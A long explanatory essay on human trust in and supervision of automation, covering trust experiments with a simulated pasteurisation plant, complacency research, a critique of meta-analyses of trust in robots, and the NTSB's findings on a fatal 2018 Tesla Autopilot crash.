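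Mode confusion is much harder to count than surprises, because a pilot who never discovers his mistake is never surprised. If Björklund's flights were typical, a pilot making 300 flights a year would experience about 10,000 mode changes and fail to look at about 4,000 of them. He would remember three surprises. Most of the unchecked changes must be harmless, often because the pilot correctly expected them. But we can't tell from the simulator studies or the survey how often he had the wrong mode in mind without consequences.

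Airlines could estimate how often pilots are wrong about the automation by stopping routine simulator training at an unpredictable moment and asking each pilot which mode is active and what the aircraft will do next. Each pilot's first answer would avoid Sarter and Woods's objection that such questions give pilots hints, and with enough pilots, even one question each would give a usable estimate. Sarter says some airlines are already introducing eye trackers into training. Those airlines could also check whether the pilots who answered wrongly had looked at the annunciation.

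## Plant-control experiments on trust and reliance

The surveys relied on pilots' memories of how much they had trusted the automation. In a laboratory, a researcher can deliberately make a machine malfunction, ask the operator about trust a few minutes later and record whether the operator keeps using the machine. The best-known experiments of this kind used a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant.

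### The plant and its faulty pump

Muir and Moray (1996) asked operators to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on as finished product. Cooler milk returns to the vat, while hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator adjusts the heater by hand but can either type in the pump's flow rate or let an automatic controller set it. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

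The experimenter can make the pump inaccurate, its display inaccurate, or both. In the rebuilt version, the pump delivered the requested flow, 10% more, or a flow that varied randomly around the request. The display could be accurate or have either of the same two errors. A constant error is easy to work around because an operator who notices that the pump delivers 10% too much can request less.

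After each run, the operators marked their answers to questions on 100-millimetre lines running from "not at all" to "extremely high". One question was about their overall trust in the pump. Others were about particular qualities, such as whether it produced the requested flow and whether they could predict its behaviour.

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators preferred manual control when they did not trust the automation, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more. Their trust depended mainly on the pump's competence, meaning how well it did its job. Wang and Pinto (2023) report in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that even temporary errors with no lasting effect on the plant could erode trust. This loss of trust may be reasonable, since a harmless error is still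 evidence that the pump can go wrong.

The correlation does not show that trust caused the operators to use the automation. Someone who leaves the controller on sees more of its good performance, so use could also increase trust. To separate these two effects, researchers have to follow trust from one trial to the next.

### How trust fell and recovered

Lee and Moray did this in 1992 with a similar plant that had two pumps and a heater, which the operator could each run automatically or by hand. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On some trials, a pump's flow differed from its setting by 15% to 35% on average.

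Trust fell sharply when a fault occurred. As Jieun Lee summarises the results, it could begin to recover even if the fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level while the fault was present. Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report, multiplied out, it reads:

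T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) + a(t)

- **T(t)** is trust on the current trial, and **T(t−1)** is trust on the trial before.
- **F** is the size of the fault. It is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.
- **P** is the performance of the operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible.
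- **a(t)** is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

Suppose the plant has been running at 80% performance without faults, and trust has settled at 9.1. A fault of size 3 then occurs, and performance drops to 70%. Leaving out the random variation, the equation gives:

T = (0.570 × 9.1) − (0.740 × 3) + (0.296 × 0) + (0.062 × 70) − (0.013 × 80) = 6.3

Trust has fallen by 2.8 points, mostly because of the fault itself. The drop in performance accounts for only 0.6 points. If the fault disappears and performance returns to 80% on the next trial, trust rises to 8.5, then returns to 9.1 after about five more good trials.

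A fault lowers the trust rating on the trial where it occurs, and 57% of that rating carries over to the next trial. The previous fault has a plus sign in front of it because its term cancels part of this carried-over loss, so trust recovers quickly at first and then more slowly.

In the first experiment of his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee found that the effects of faults spread over several trials. Yet Moray told Raeth and Reising that including faults from more than one trial back did not make the equation fit any better. The same carry-over reconciles these findings, because older faults matter only through their effect on earlier trust ratings.

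If a fault continues and performance stays the same, the equation predicts that trust will keep falling until it levels off. It predicts that trust will recover during the fault only if performance improves, for example because the operator learns to compensate. On this reading, operators regained some trust because the plant was running better, although the pump was still faulty.

The equation describes the data from one experiment and fails outside the range of those data. With no faults and performance steady at 95%, it predicts that trust will settle at 10.8, above the scale's maximum of 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that the model doesn't explain why the effects of past trust, performance and faults should be added together. Raeth and Reising nevertheless adapted it for fighter pilots, adding a term for danger and different memory patterns for experienced and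 inexperienced pilots. They tested it by running invented missions through the equation, so their results don't show whether pilots behave as the model predicts.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) presents a later model that treats trust as following a Beta distribution, which is bounded, so its predictions stay within the trust scale. The paper reports that the model predicted people's trust more accurately than existing models. It also reviews several experiments in which failures changed trust much more than successes did. Two people can therefore give the same rating while their trust is moving in opposite directions, one recovering from a failure and the other about to lose more.

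### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators deciding whether to switch to manual control also have to consider how well they would do the job. Lee and Moray suggested in 1992 that people weigh their trust in the automatic controller against their confidence in their own manual control. In a second paper in 1994, they found that the difference between the two varied with how much people used the automation.

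For example, an operator who rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5 will tend to use the automatic controller. A colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 9 will tend to take manual control. Their trust ratings alone would give no hint of this difference.

John Lee's thesis reports the underlying analysis, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards automatic or manual control. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result and showed that the operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

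These high percentages do not measure the influence of trust alone. Some of the fit comes from the individual biases, and models of this type also use a person's recent behaviour to predict what they will do next. If an operator rarely changes modes, such a model can predict the next trial well without explaining why the operator preferred that mode.

Operators' self-confidence can also be wrong. Bainbridge warned that manual skill fades when automation does most of the work. If operators' confidence does not fade with it, they may take over from a controller that would have done better. Regular manual practice might solve this problem, though more reliable automation would not, because practice would maintain the skill and show operators how good they are.

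### Failures that nobody caught

Besides choosing a mode, operators decide how closely to watch automation they have left running. In another of John Lee's experiments, they monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. Someone who does trust it may check too rarely to catch a failure.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had non-pilots keep a cursor on target and manage a fuel system by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most of the malfunctions. Participants had to step in when the automation missed one. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

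People whose automation had constant reliability detected only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected about four-fifths. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures well, and the difference between constant and variable reliability disappeared.

Multitasking matters because it draws attention away from the gauges. The cursor drifts off target as soon as a person neglects it, but neglecting the gauges usually has no consequences. A person with no other task can watch the gauges without neglecting anything else. A designer who tests whether people can catch automation failures therefore needs to have them do the rest of their job at the same time, or the results will be too optimistic.

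Lee and See describe a related study in which Singh and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low, which is the opposite of what the questionnaire's name would suggest. Lee and See speculate that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to how well the automation is working.

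Neville Moray, who had worked on the pasteurisation experiments, raised a more basic objection, that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. Checking a reliable machine takes time away from other work, so even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures that occur between checks. Before calling an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked.

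Suppose each check loses one litre of production, and an undetected fault wastes two litres a minute. If faults occur about once every 100 minutes, checking every ten minutes minimises losses, and a fault lasts five minutes on average before the operator finds it. If faults occur only once every 10,000 minutes, checking every 100 minutes minimises losses, and a fault lasts 50 minutes on average. An operator who kept checking every ten minutes would be more vigilant but would lose about five times as much production as necessary.

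In the more reliable plant, an operator following the best policy might not look at the pump for over an hour. If a fault then occurred, an investigator might mistake this for complacency. But the best policy depends on the consequences of missing a fault. If an undetected fault could kill someone, the operator should check much more often, or the plant should have an independent alarm.

Moray's objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which counted missed failures without establishing how often participants checked the gauges or should have. But the objection does not fully explain the results. With the less reliable constant automation, participants had to catch nearly half of all malfunctions themselves, so rarely checking made sense only if they thought the gauges mattered much less than the other tasks.

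Wang and Pinto discuss a working definition under which a person is complacent only if they are monitoring automation, check it less often than would be optimal, and perform worse as a result. This is stricter than everyday use of the word. They cite a survey in which more than half of leading airline captains considered complacency the main cause of accidents, but accident reports seldom establish what the optimal rate of checking would have been.

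### What appropriate trust rests on

The pasteurisation experiments mostly varied how well the automation performed. In Lee and See's 2004 model, people can base their trust on performance, which is what the automation does and has done, but also on process, which is how it works, and purpose, which is why its designers built it.

An operator who has only watched an automatic pump controller deliver the right flow knows about its performance but has no warning that it might fail in new conditions. If the operator also knows that the controller's calculations assume a full vat, they can expect trouble when the level is low. Knowing that its designers intended it for steady running would be a reason not to rely on it during start-up.

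People also use one kind of information to infer another, for example by guessing how a controller works from what it does. Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on only one. Someone who understands why a failure happened can keep trusting the automation in other conditions, whereas someone who knows only its past performance has to decide how much one failure should count.

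In their model, this information shapes a person's beliefs about the automation, and those beliefs influence trust. Trust influences the intention to rely on the automation, which leads to reliance if nothing prevents it. Reliance can also affect later trust. Someone who switches the controller off no longer sees how well it would have performed, so distrust can outlast the fault that caused it.

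Presenting all three kinds of information does not guarantee appropriate trust. Lee and See think people sometimes reason about the evidence but also judge automation by its category, much as they trust an unfamiliar engineer because engineers are trained and regulated. Lee and See also regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, so an accurate display can still leave people trusting the system too much or too little.

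Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, its resolution (how well it separates high capability from low) and its specificity, which can be functional or temporal. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability.

Suppose an aid that diagnoses plant faults is right 95% of the time when its sensors are clean and 60% of the time when they are dirty, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator working without the aid is right 75% of the time and knows it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude rather than an estimate, but to keep the example simple, we represent trust by the operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy. The operator uses the aid whenever this estimate is above 75%.

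| Estimate with clean sensors | Estimate with dirty sensors | Quality of trust | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | Good calibration and resolution | 85% |
| 80% | 45% | 15 points too low in both conditions, but good resolution | 85% |
| 80% | 76% | Almost right on average, but poor resolution | 77.5% |

An operator with either of the first two sets of estimates uses the aid when its sensors are clean and works by hand when they are dirty. With the third set, the operator always uses the aid, even though the average estimate of 78% is within a point of the aid's true average of 77.5%. Resolution matters more than calibration here because the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 75%.

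The operator also has to notice when the sensors get dirty. Knowing both accuracy figures is little help without this temporal specificity. If the aid recommends repairs as well as diagnosing faults, the operator needs functional specificity too, because the aid may be much better at one than the other. The operator's self-confidence also has to be accurate. An operator who wrongly believes he is right 97% of the time will never use the aid, and will make more mistakes than any of the operators in the table.

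### Whether ratings predict reliance

In Jieun Lee's repeat of the Muir and Moray experiment, trust in the pump correlated with the proportion of time in automatic mode at only r = .31, so differences in trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. This result suggests caution in using trust questionnaires to predict how people will use a system.

Even this figure is uncertain, because the 324 ratings behind it came from only nine people, after Lee excluded three who had let the plant crash. Three of the nine always controlled the pump by hand and another three always left it on automatic, so their trust could rise or fall without changing their behaviour. The pump errors may also have been too mild to make people switch. Average trust stayed above 70 out of 100 in all nine conditions, and the type of error had no clear overall effect on it.

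The result is not directly comparable with the much higher percentages in John Lee's thesis, because those came from a model that also included self-confidence and individual bias. Both findings could be correct if trust helps predict reliance mainly in combination with other information.

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the replication, focuses on how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended first on faith that the machine would cope with future situations, then on whether operators could count on it, and only later on whether they could predict its behaviour. In the replication, whether operators could count on the pump best predicted their trust throughout. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human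 intervention*. The failure concerns the stages of trust, as the replication again found a link between trust and use, although a weak one.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. People generally rely more on automation they trust, but the strength of this relationship varies widely, and workload, risk and the environment also affect whether people use automation. They cite evidence that the relationship is stronger when the automation is complex and the situation is new, which makes sense because people then have less other information to guide them.

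Timing may explain some of the mismatch. The same review describes a model by Gao and Lee in which an operator's preference for automatic control combines the previous preference with new information, so it changes gradually. Suppose the preference stands at +5, and a failure then leaves trust 5 points below self-confidence. If each trial's preference is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the current difference (trust minus self-confidence), it falls to 3, 1.4, 0.1 and then −0.9. The operator keeps using the automation for three more trials and switches to manual control on the fourth. An experimenter who compared trust and use right after the failure would wrongly conclude that they were unrelated, because the change in trust had not yet affected the operator's behaviour.

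## The trust meta-analyses of Hancock and colleagues

Jieun Lee's repeat of the pasteurisation experiment drew its trust ratings from nine people, and a study that small can easily mislead. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and see how much their results vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) did this for trust in robots.

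The US Army Research Laboratory paid for the work. Soldiers' attitudes to their robots varied widely at the time. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts. In Iraq, soldiers never used a combat robot called SWORD in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely.

Unlike most other automation, robots move around, sometimes look like people or animals, and often act at a distance from their operators. Hancock and colleagues thought people might therefore trust robots differently, but found few if any studies directly comparing the two. They left out research on other automation, such as decision aids.

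### The three-part model

In Hancock and colleagues' model, trust depends on the robot, the human and the environment. Robot factors include performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as the robot's personality, how human it looks and how close it is. Human factors include abilities, such as expertise, and characteristics, such as age, personality and attitudes to robots. Environmental factors include the type of task and aspects of how the team works together, such as its culture and communication.

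Hancock and colleagues chose the factors by reviewing the literature on trust in automation and robots and consulting experts from the military, industry and academia who were willing and available. The experts confirmed the factors from the literature, suggested others and pointed out missing articles. The researchers then searched again, combining "robot" and "trust" with individual factors such as "workload" and "false alarm".

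Hancock and colleagues chose the categories before analysing any data, so the results can't show that these are the right ones. For example, they counted culture as environmental, but it could equally be a characteristic of the person.

The model also includes self-confidence, expertise and a general tendency to trust, but none of the pooled results concerned them. This is a serious gap because John Lee had found that operators' self-confidence helped predict whether they used automation.

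### Combining the studies

A longer Army report on the same analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), describes how the researchers reduced 168 articles to 19. They excluded 78 articles about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that reported no data, 23 that did not measure trust as an outcome, and 6 that lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect.

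Some of the remaining articles reported correlations, some compared groups and some did both, so the researchers ran two analyses. One covered 69 correlations from ten studies, and the other covered 47 experimental comparisons from 11 studies. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely trust varies with some factor. For comparisons between groups they used d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread.

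The pooling itself had four steps:

1. Calculate an effect size for each result.
2. Put experiments that tested the same people repeatedly on the same scale as those that compared separate groups.
3. Give more weight to the more precise results, which usually come from larger studies.
4. Take the weighted average, then estimate how much of the disagreement between studies could be due to chance.

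Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.10 and a study of 150 finds 0.40. The simple average is 0.25, but the weighted average is about 0.33 because the second study counts roughly three times as much.

### The 2011 results

The table shows the pooled effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Hancock and colleagues reported them. A positive figure means more trust.

| Factors | Correlational studies | Average r | Experimental studies | Average d |
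|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10 | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 11 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Robot | 8 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) |
| Human | 7 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 2 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 5 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) |
| Robot performance | 5 | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Robot attributes | 5 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 8 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |

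If performance and trust correlate at 0.34, differences in performance account for about 12% of the variation in trust. Someone whose robot performs better than the median has about a 61% chance of reporting above-median trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The experimental figure for performance, 0.71, means that a random person from the higher-trust condition would report more trust than a random person from the other condition about 69% of the time. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15, the average ratings would be about 11 points apart. (These translations assume that the scores follow a bell curve.)

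For two equal groups, a d of 0.71 corresponds to an r of about 0.33, so the two analyses' results for performance are close. Their results for attributes differ: the experimental figure corresponds to an r of about 0.23, but the correlational studies gave only 0.03. One likely reason is that the two sets of studies covered different attributes. Most of the correlations concerned how human the robot looked, whereas the experiments mainly compared types of robot or tested whether people trusted a robot in the same room more than one on a screen.

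Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust, and that the environment had a moderate influence. They found little evidence that characteristics of the human affected trust.

### What the averages rest on

The appendices to the Army report list every effect size, and these make the conclusion about performance look much less secure. The correlation of 0.34 comes from 19 results in five studies. The six highest, from 0.48 to 0.86, come from two studies that, judging by their titles, were not about robots. One concerned trust in automation during deception detection, and the other surveyed pilots' opinions about cockpit automation. The remaining 13 correlations have a simple average of almost exactly zero.

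The experimental figure comes from two studies with similar results, 0.71 and 0.74, but they tested different things. One, a doctoral dissertation, varied reliability, and in eight of its nine comparisons people trusted the more reliable system more. The other varied how a robot behaved around bystanders, who generally trusted slower behaviour more. The bystanders may have been judging whether the robot was safe to stand near rather than how well it did its job.

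The dissertation also supplied 26 of the 69 correlations. Its title refers to decision aids, which the researchers had meant to exclude, but the appendix describes them as robots. The dissertation's nine correlations between reliability and trust average about zero, even though its experimental results show a clear effect of reliability. Neither publication explains the difference.

There is still good evidence that people trust reliable machines more. Faults clearly lowered trust in the pasteurisation experiments, where researchers controlled when the faults happened. But the 2011 meta-analysis adds less independent support than one would expect from its figures, and it can't establish that performance matters more than everything else.

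The figures for human factors are weaker still. One of the two experimental studies compared men with women and found almost no difference (0.01). The other compared age groups and found that young adults trusted robots considerably more than older adults (−0.88). For the two studies to average −0.02, the gender study would need roughly 30 times the weight of the age study, which is hard to reconcile with a total of only 202 participants.

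Even a correctly weighted average would mean little, because the sign of the age effect depends on which group the researchers subtract from which, and subtracting the other way would have given +0.88. In the environmental category, differences between cultures were counted as positive whichever group trusted the robot more. Americans trusted robots more than Chinese participants did in two studies, and Chinese participants trusted them more than Germans did in a third, which had by far the largest effect (1.70). If the researchers had always subtracted the Chinese figure from the Western one, the simple average of the five environmental studies would have fallen from about 0.54 to −0.14.

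So the contrast between a moderate effect of environment and no effect of human factors comes partly from the choice of which direction of each difference to count as positive. The researchers could have compared how much culture and age matter by averaging the sizes of the differences and ignoring their direction.

Positive and negative values also offset each other in the human correlations, which average only 0.09 but range from −0.52 to 0.77. Eleven of the 17 are at least 0.25 in size, whether positive or negative, which Hancock and colleagues would class as medium or large. All four correlations for personality are positive, between 0.35 and 0.77. Those for attitudes to robots include both strongly positive and strongly negative values, possibly because a high score meant a favourable attitude on some questionnaires and an unfavourable one on others.

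#### Disagreement between the studies

According to the journal article, random differences between samples explained only about 5% of the variation in the overall correlations and 3% for performance, but 36% for the experiments. A common guideline treats studies as measuring the same effect only if this share reaches about 75%.

The confidence intervals do not appear to reflect how much the studies' results differed. The interval for the overall correlation, 0.21 to 0.31, is about what a single study of all 1,228 participants would give. If we treat the ten studies as a sample of the studies researchers might have run, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 0.5. The interval for performance would then include zero, because it is based on five studies whose results differed even more.

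The article is also inconsistent about the correlation between environmental factors and trust. Its confidence interval includes zero in the text but runs from 0.02 to 0.20 in the table. The Army report has the same mismatch. If the table is right, the researchers had slightly better evidence for an environmental effect than they claimed, though the interval is probably too narrow.

#### How the studies measured trust

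Nearly all the studies asked people about their trust once, after they had interacted with the robot. A single rating can't show whether trust is rising or falling, and operators may not act on the trust they report, as the pasteurisation experiments showed. Hancock and colleagues recommended measuring behaviour as well.

The Army report states this limitation more bluntly than the journal article. Participants did not have to put themselves at risk, and often only said whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation. The report calls the evidence "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world. Lee and See define trust as involving vulnerability, so some of these studies may have measured a general opinion of the robot rather than trust.

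The researchers also warned that their results came from few studies and could change. They said too few studies had examined human characteristics to conclude that these are unimportant. The simpler summary that robot performance matters most omits this warning.

### How later analyses changed the picture

Hancock's group later applied the three-part approach to automation in general, to artificial intelligence and to trust between people. Its 2021 update on robots, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three categories but replaced "environment" with the broader term "context". It found significant influences on trust in all three, including the human category, for which the 2011 analysis had found little evidence. A significant influence can still be small, so this finding does not show that human factors matter as much as performance.

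The group's 2023 analysis of trust between people had far more data, with 2,125 correlations and 60 experimental effects from 338 publications. The trustor (the person deciding whether to trust) takes the place of the human in the robot model, and the trustee takes the place of the robot. How trustworthy the trustor considered the trustee correlated at 0.27 with the trustor's characteristics, 0.34 with the trustee's characteristics, and 0.28 with context.

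The gap between the categories was therefore much smaller than in the 2011 correlations for robots. But the average for human factors again depends heavily on which factors it includes. Commitment, for example to a team, correlated with trust at 0.44, compared with 0.22 for a general tendency to trust, 0.10 for gender and 0.07 for age. Commitment may partly result from trust, since people tend to commit to those they already trust. This analysis also listed culture among the characteristics of the trusting person, so the categories were no longer divided in the same way.

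As with the robot results, competence mattered more than appearance. The other person's expertise correlated with trust at 0.41 and their reliability at 0.32, compared with 0.11 for physical appearance. But people may judge each other differently from machines, so these correlations only indirectly support the 2011 conclusion about performance.

#### An independent follow-up

In 2024, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, a group based mainly in Britain, published *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a follow-up covering robot studies from January 2011 to June 2020. They screened more than 5,000 search results, most of which were irrelevant or not empirical studies. They could use only 21 of the remaining 583, because the others did not measure trust suitably or report enough data. Twelve of the 21 measured behaviour, alone or alongside a questionnaire, so the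 field had begun to address one of the main weaknesses of the earlier work.

The average effect was g = 0.36, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples. This is about half the overall experimental effect from 2011. The two analyses covered different factors, so the drop does not necessarily mean the original effects were too large.

McKenna and colleagues also estimated that the effect in a new study would likely fall between −0.74 and 1.45, a range called a prediction interval. After they removed four outliers, the average effect was 0.33 and the interval narrowed to −0.12 to 0.78. The interval still included zero, so a designer who changed a robot in one of the ways these studies tested could not be confident that trust would rise.

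They then sorted the studies by what made the user vulnerable:

| Situation | Average g |
|---|---|
| The user relies on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 |
| The robot asks for sensitive information | 0.26 |
| The user could lose out in an economic game | 0.26 |
| The user is near a large, heavy robot | 0.13 |

Only the first average was clearly different from zero, and McKenna and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on improving robot performance. Their results do not support this well, because a direct test found no significant difference between the four situations (p = 0.53). The first may only appear to have a larger effect.

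The studies in the first group had people rely on a robot, but many did not vary how well the robot performed. One compared a robot that made neutral comments with one that made comments expressing vulnerability (g = 0.81), and another compared a robot with a tablet (g = 0.63). The average of 0.49 therefore partly reflects a robot's manner and form. One study compared robots with and without a learning algorithm, which is closer to a test of performance, but McKenna and colleagues classed its very large effect, 3.03, as an outlier.

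#### Larger reviews of AI

Research on AI has since produced much larger meta-analyses. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies, about five times as many effects as the 2011 robot analysis. Yu examined whether the results depended on how researchers measured trust and on whether the AI was physical or virtual, and noted that researchers still disagree about what trust means.

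Other reviews measured preference or acceptance rather than trust. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain why people prefer humans to AI in some studies and AI to humans in others, and *From Tools to Agents* combines data from more than 119,000 people on whether they accept AI. Someone can prefer or accept an AI system without trusting it in a particular situation, for instance because it is cheaper. These reviews therefore can't directly confirm or overturn the 2011 results.

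### Why more trust can mean worse calibration

Designers can change a robot's performance and attributes more easily than they can change its users, and Hancock and colleagues hoped that designers could use their results to correct trust that was too high or too low. But the pooled studies measured how much people trusted the robot, so a positive effect shows only that trust rose. To know whether calibration improved, we also need to know what the robot could do and whether people had trusted it too much or too little beforehand.

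Suppose one search robot succeeds 90% of the time and its users expect 75%, while another succeeds 60% of the time and its users expect 65%. A friendlier voice raises both expectations by 15 points. Users of the first robot now expect 90%, which matches its actual success rate. Users of the second expect 80%, so they overestimate it by 20 points instead of five. A meta-analysis would record the same positive effect for both robots.

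Improving a robot's performance can worsen calibration if users' trust doesn't rise enough to match. If engineers raised the second robot's success rate to 90% and users' expectations rose only from 65% to 75%, users would go from slightly overestimating the robot to underestimating it by 15 points.

The distinction between performance and attributes is still useful because an attribute can raise trust without making the robot any more capable, which weakens the link between trust and capability. Reliability should affect trust, even if people respond to it too much or too little. Some attributes also carry useful information. For example, a robot that moves slowly near people may be safer.

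The experiments on physical presence show how easily trust can change without any change in a robot's competence. In three studies listed in the Army report, people trusted a robot more when it was physically with them than when they saw it remotely, with effect sizes between 0.37 and 1.45. The higher trust could still have been an improvement if people had underestimated the remote robot, but the listed effects don't show whether they had.

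Manner can have a similar effect. The Army report cites earlier work suggesting that politeness can make up for low reliability in winning people's trust. This helps a designer who only wants people to accept a robot, but it is a concern for a supervisor who has to notice when the robot is failing, because politeness could hide the difference between a good robot and a poor one. In one of the 2011 studies, however, people placed more trust in the robot with less social intelligence.

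A reasonable argument for making a capable robot appealing is that people who reject it never see how well it works. An attractive design could get them to try it and then judge it on its performance. This works only if they get clear feedback about failures and change their minds when they see them. If failures are rare or hard to notice, the good first impression could last much longer than it should.

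Hancock and colleagues also recommended training that encourages trust in specific robots, but this can be risky. They cite the robot SWORD as an example of how hard it is to trust robots. Soldiers had seen or heard of malfunctions that made it move unexpectedly, so their distrust may have been well calibrated. Training them to trust SWORD before engineers had fixed the problem could have put them in danger.

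Hancock and colleagues called for studies comparing people's perceptions of robots with what the robots can actually do. One such study could test a reliable and an unreliable robot, each with a plain and an appealing design. If the appealing design raised trust in both robots but left a clear difference in trust between them, people could still tell which one needed closer supervision. If it narrowed that difference, the design would have made supervision harder, even if average trust had increased.

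Useful information can also reduce trust. The Army report gives the example of a robot that has trouble getting around certain obstacles. People who know this can watch the robot closely near those obstacles and attend to other work the rest of the time. They might still rate the robot lower overall than people who didn't know about the problem. The warning would then count as a negative effect in a meta-analysis of trust, even though it helped them supervise the robot better.

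## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Many participants in the robot studies risked nothing by trusting the wrong machine, but a driver who trusts a partly automated car too much can die or kill other people on the road.

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver remains responsible. The driver has to watch the road and the automation, know what the automation can't handle, and be ready to take over at any moment.

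Drivers of partly automated cars exercise supervisory control, as pilots do, but with less support. Airline pilots practise with their automation in a simulator and fly with a colleague who may notice what they miss. Car owners mostly teach themselves. The manual for the 2017 Tesla Model X contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, but drivers only had to accept an on-screen notice before using it.

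Drivers also have much less time. The crew at Strasbourg had 58 seconds between starting the descent and hitting the mountain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to notice a developing crash and react.

### Mountain View, 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer crashed in Mountain View, California, while driving to work in a Model X with Autopilot on. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's log.

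The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph in a lane that ran beside a left-hand exit. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement that ends at a concrete barrier, separated the two lanes. About 5.9 seconds and 560 feet from the barrier, Autopilot steered left into the gore. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital.

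The car gave no warning that it had left its lane. Its collision warning and automatic braking did not respond, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not barriers. The driver did not brake or steer. The NTSB could not determine exactly why Autopilot turned left, but the line on the right of the gore was worn, and Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost track of its lane or followed the stronger line on the left.

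A strategy game was open on the driver's phone, which was using data at a rate consistent with online play. The records can't show whether he was holding the phone. The same game had also been active during his commute on each of the four previous days, with Autopilot on.

He also knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it had almost made him hit the median "again". In 15 days of data from the car's log, the NTSB found two earlier swerves that seemed to have happened near the gore. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. So he could supervise the system well when he was paying attention, and lack of knowledge doesn't explain why he failed to on the day he died. But if Autopilot got past the gore safely on most mornings, he may have come to treat the swerves as exceptions.

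According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore and the driver did not respond, because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The evidence for distraction is fairly direct, while overreliance is a reasonable inference from his behaviour. Moray asked how often an operator needs to check the automation. Here a fault could kill the driver within six seconds, so he needed to check too often to play a game safely.

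The board also blamed the way Tesla monitored drivers. Autopilot sensed small turning forces on the steering wheel to judge whether a driver was engaged. It had warned this driver twice earlier in the trip, once with both a sound and a visual alert. It gave no warnings in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, because the software allowed three minutes without a detectable touch in those conditions. The NTSB concluded that touch was a poor measure of engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a hand on the wheel doesn't reliably show where the driver is looking.

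Tesla told the NTSB that drivers were responsible for deciding where to use Autopilot, and that it was safe on many kinds of road if they stayed attentive. The NTSB replied that a system relying on constant attention and good judgement from every driver was "designed to fail", because Tesla could foresee that people would misuse it. By then the NTSB had investigated four Autopilot crashes, and in all four the driver had stopped supervising.

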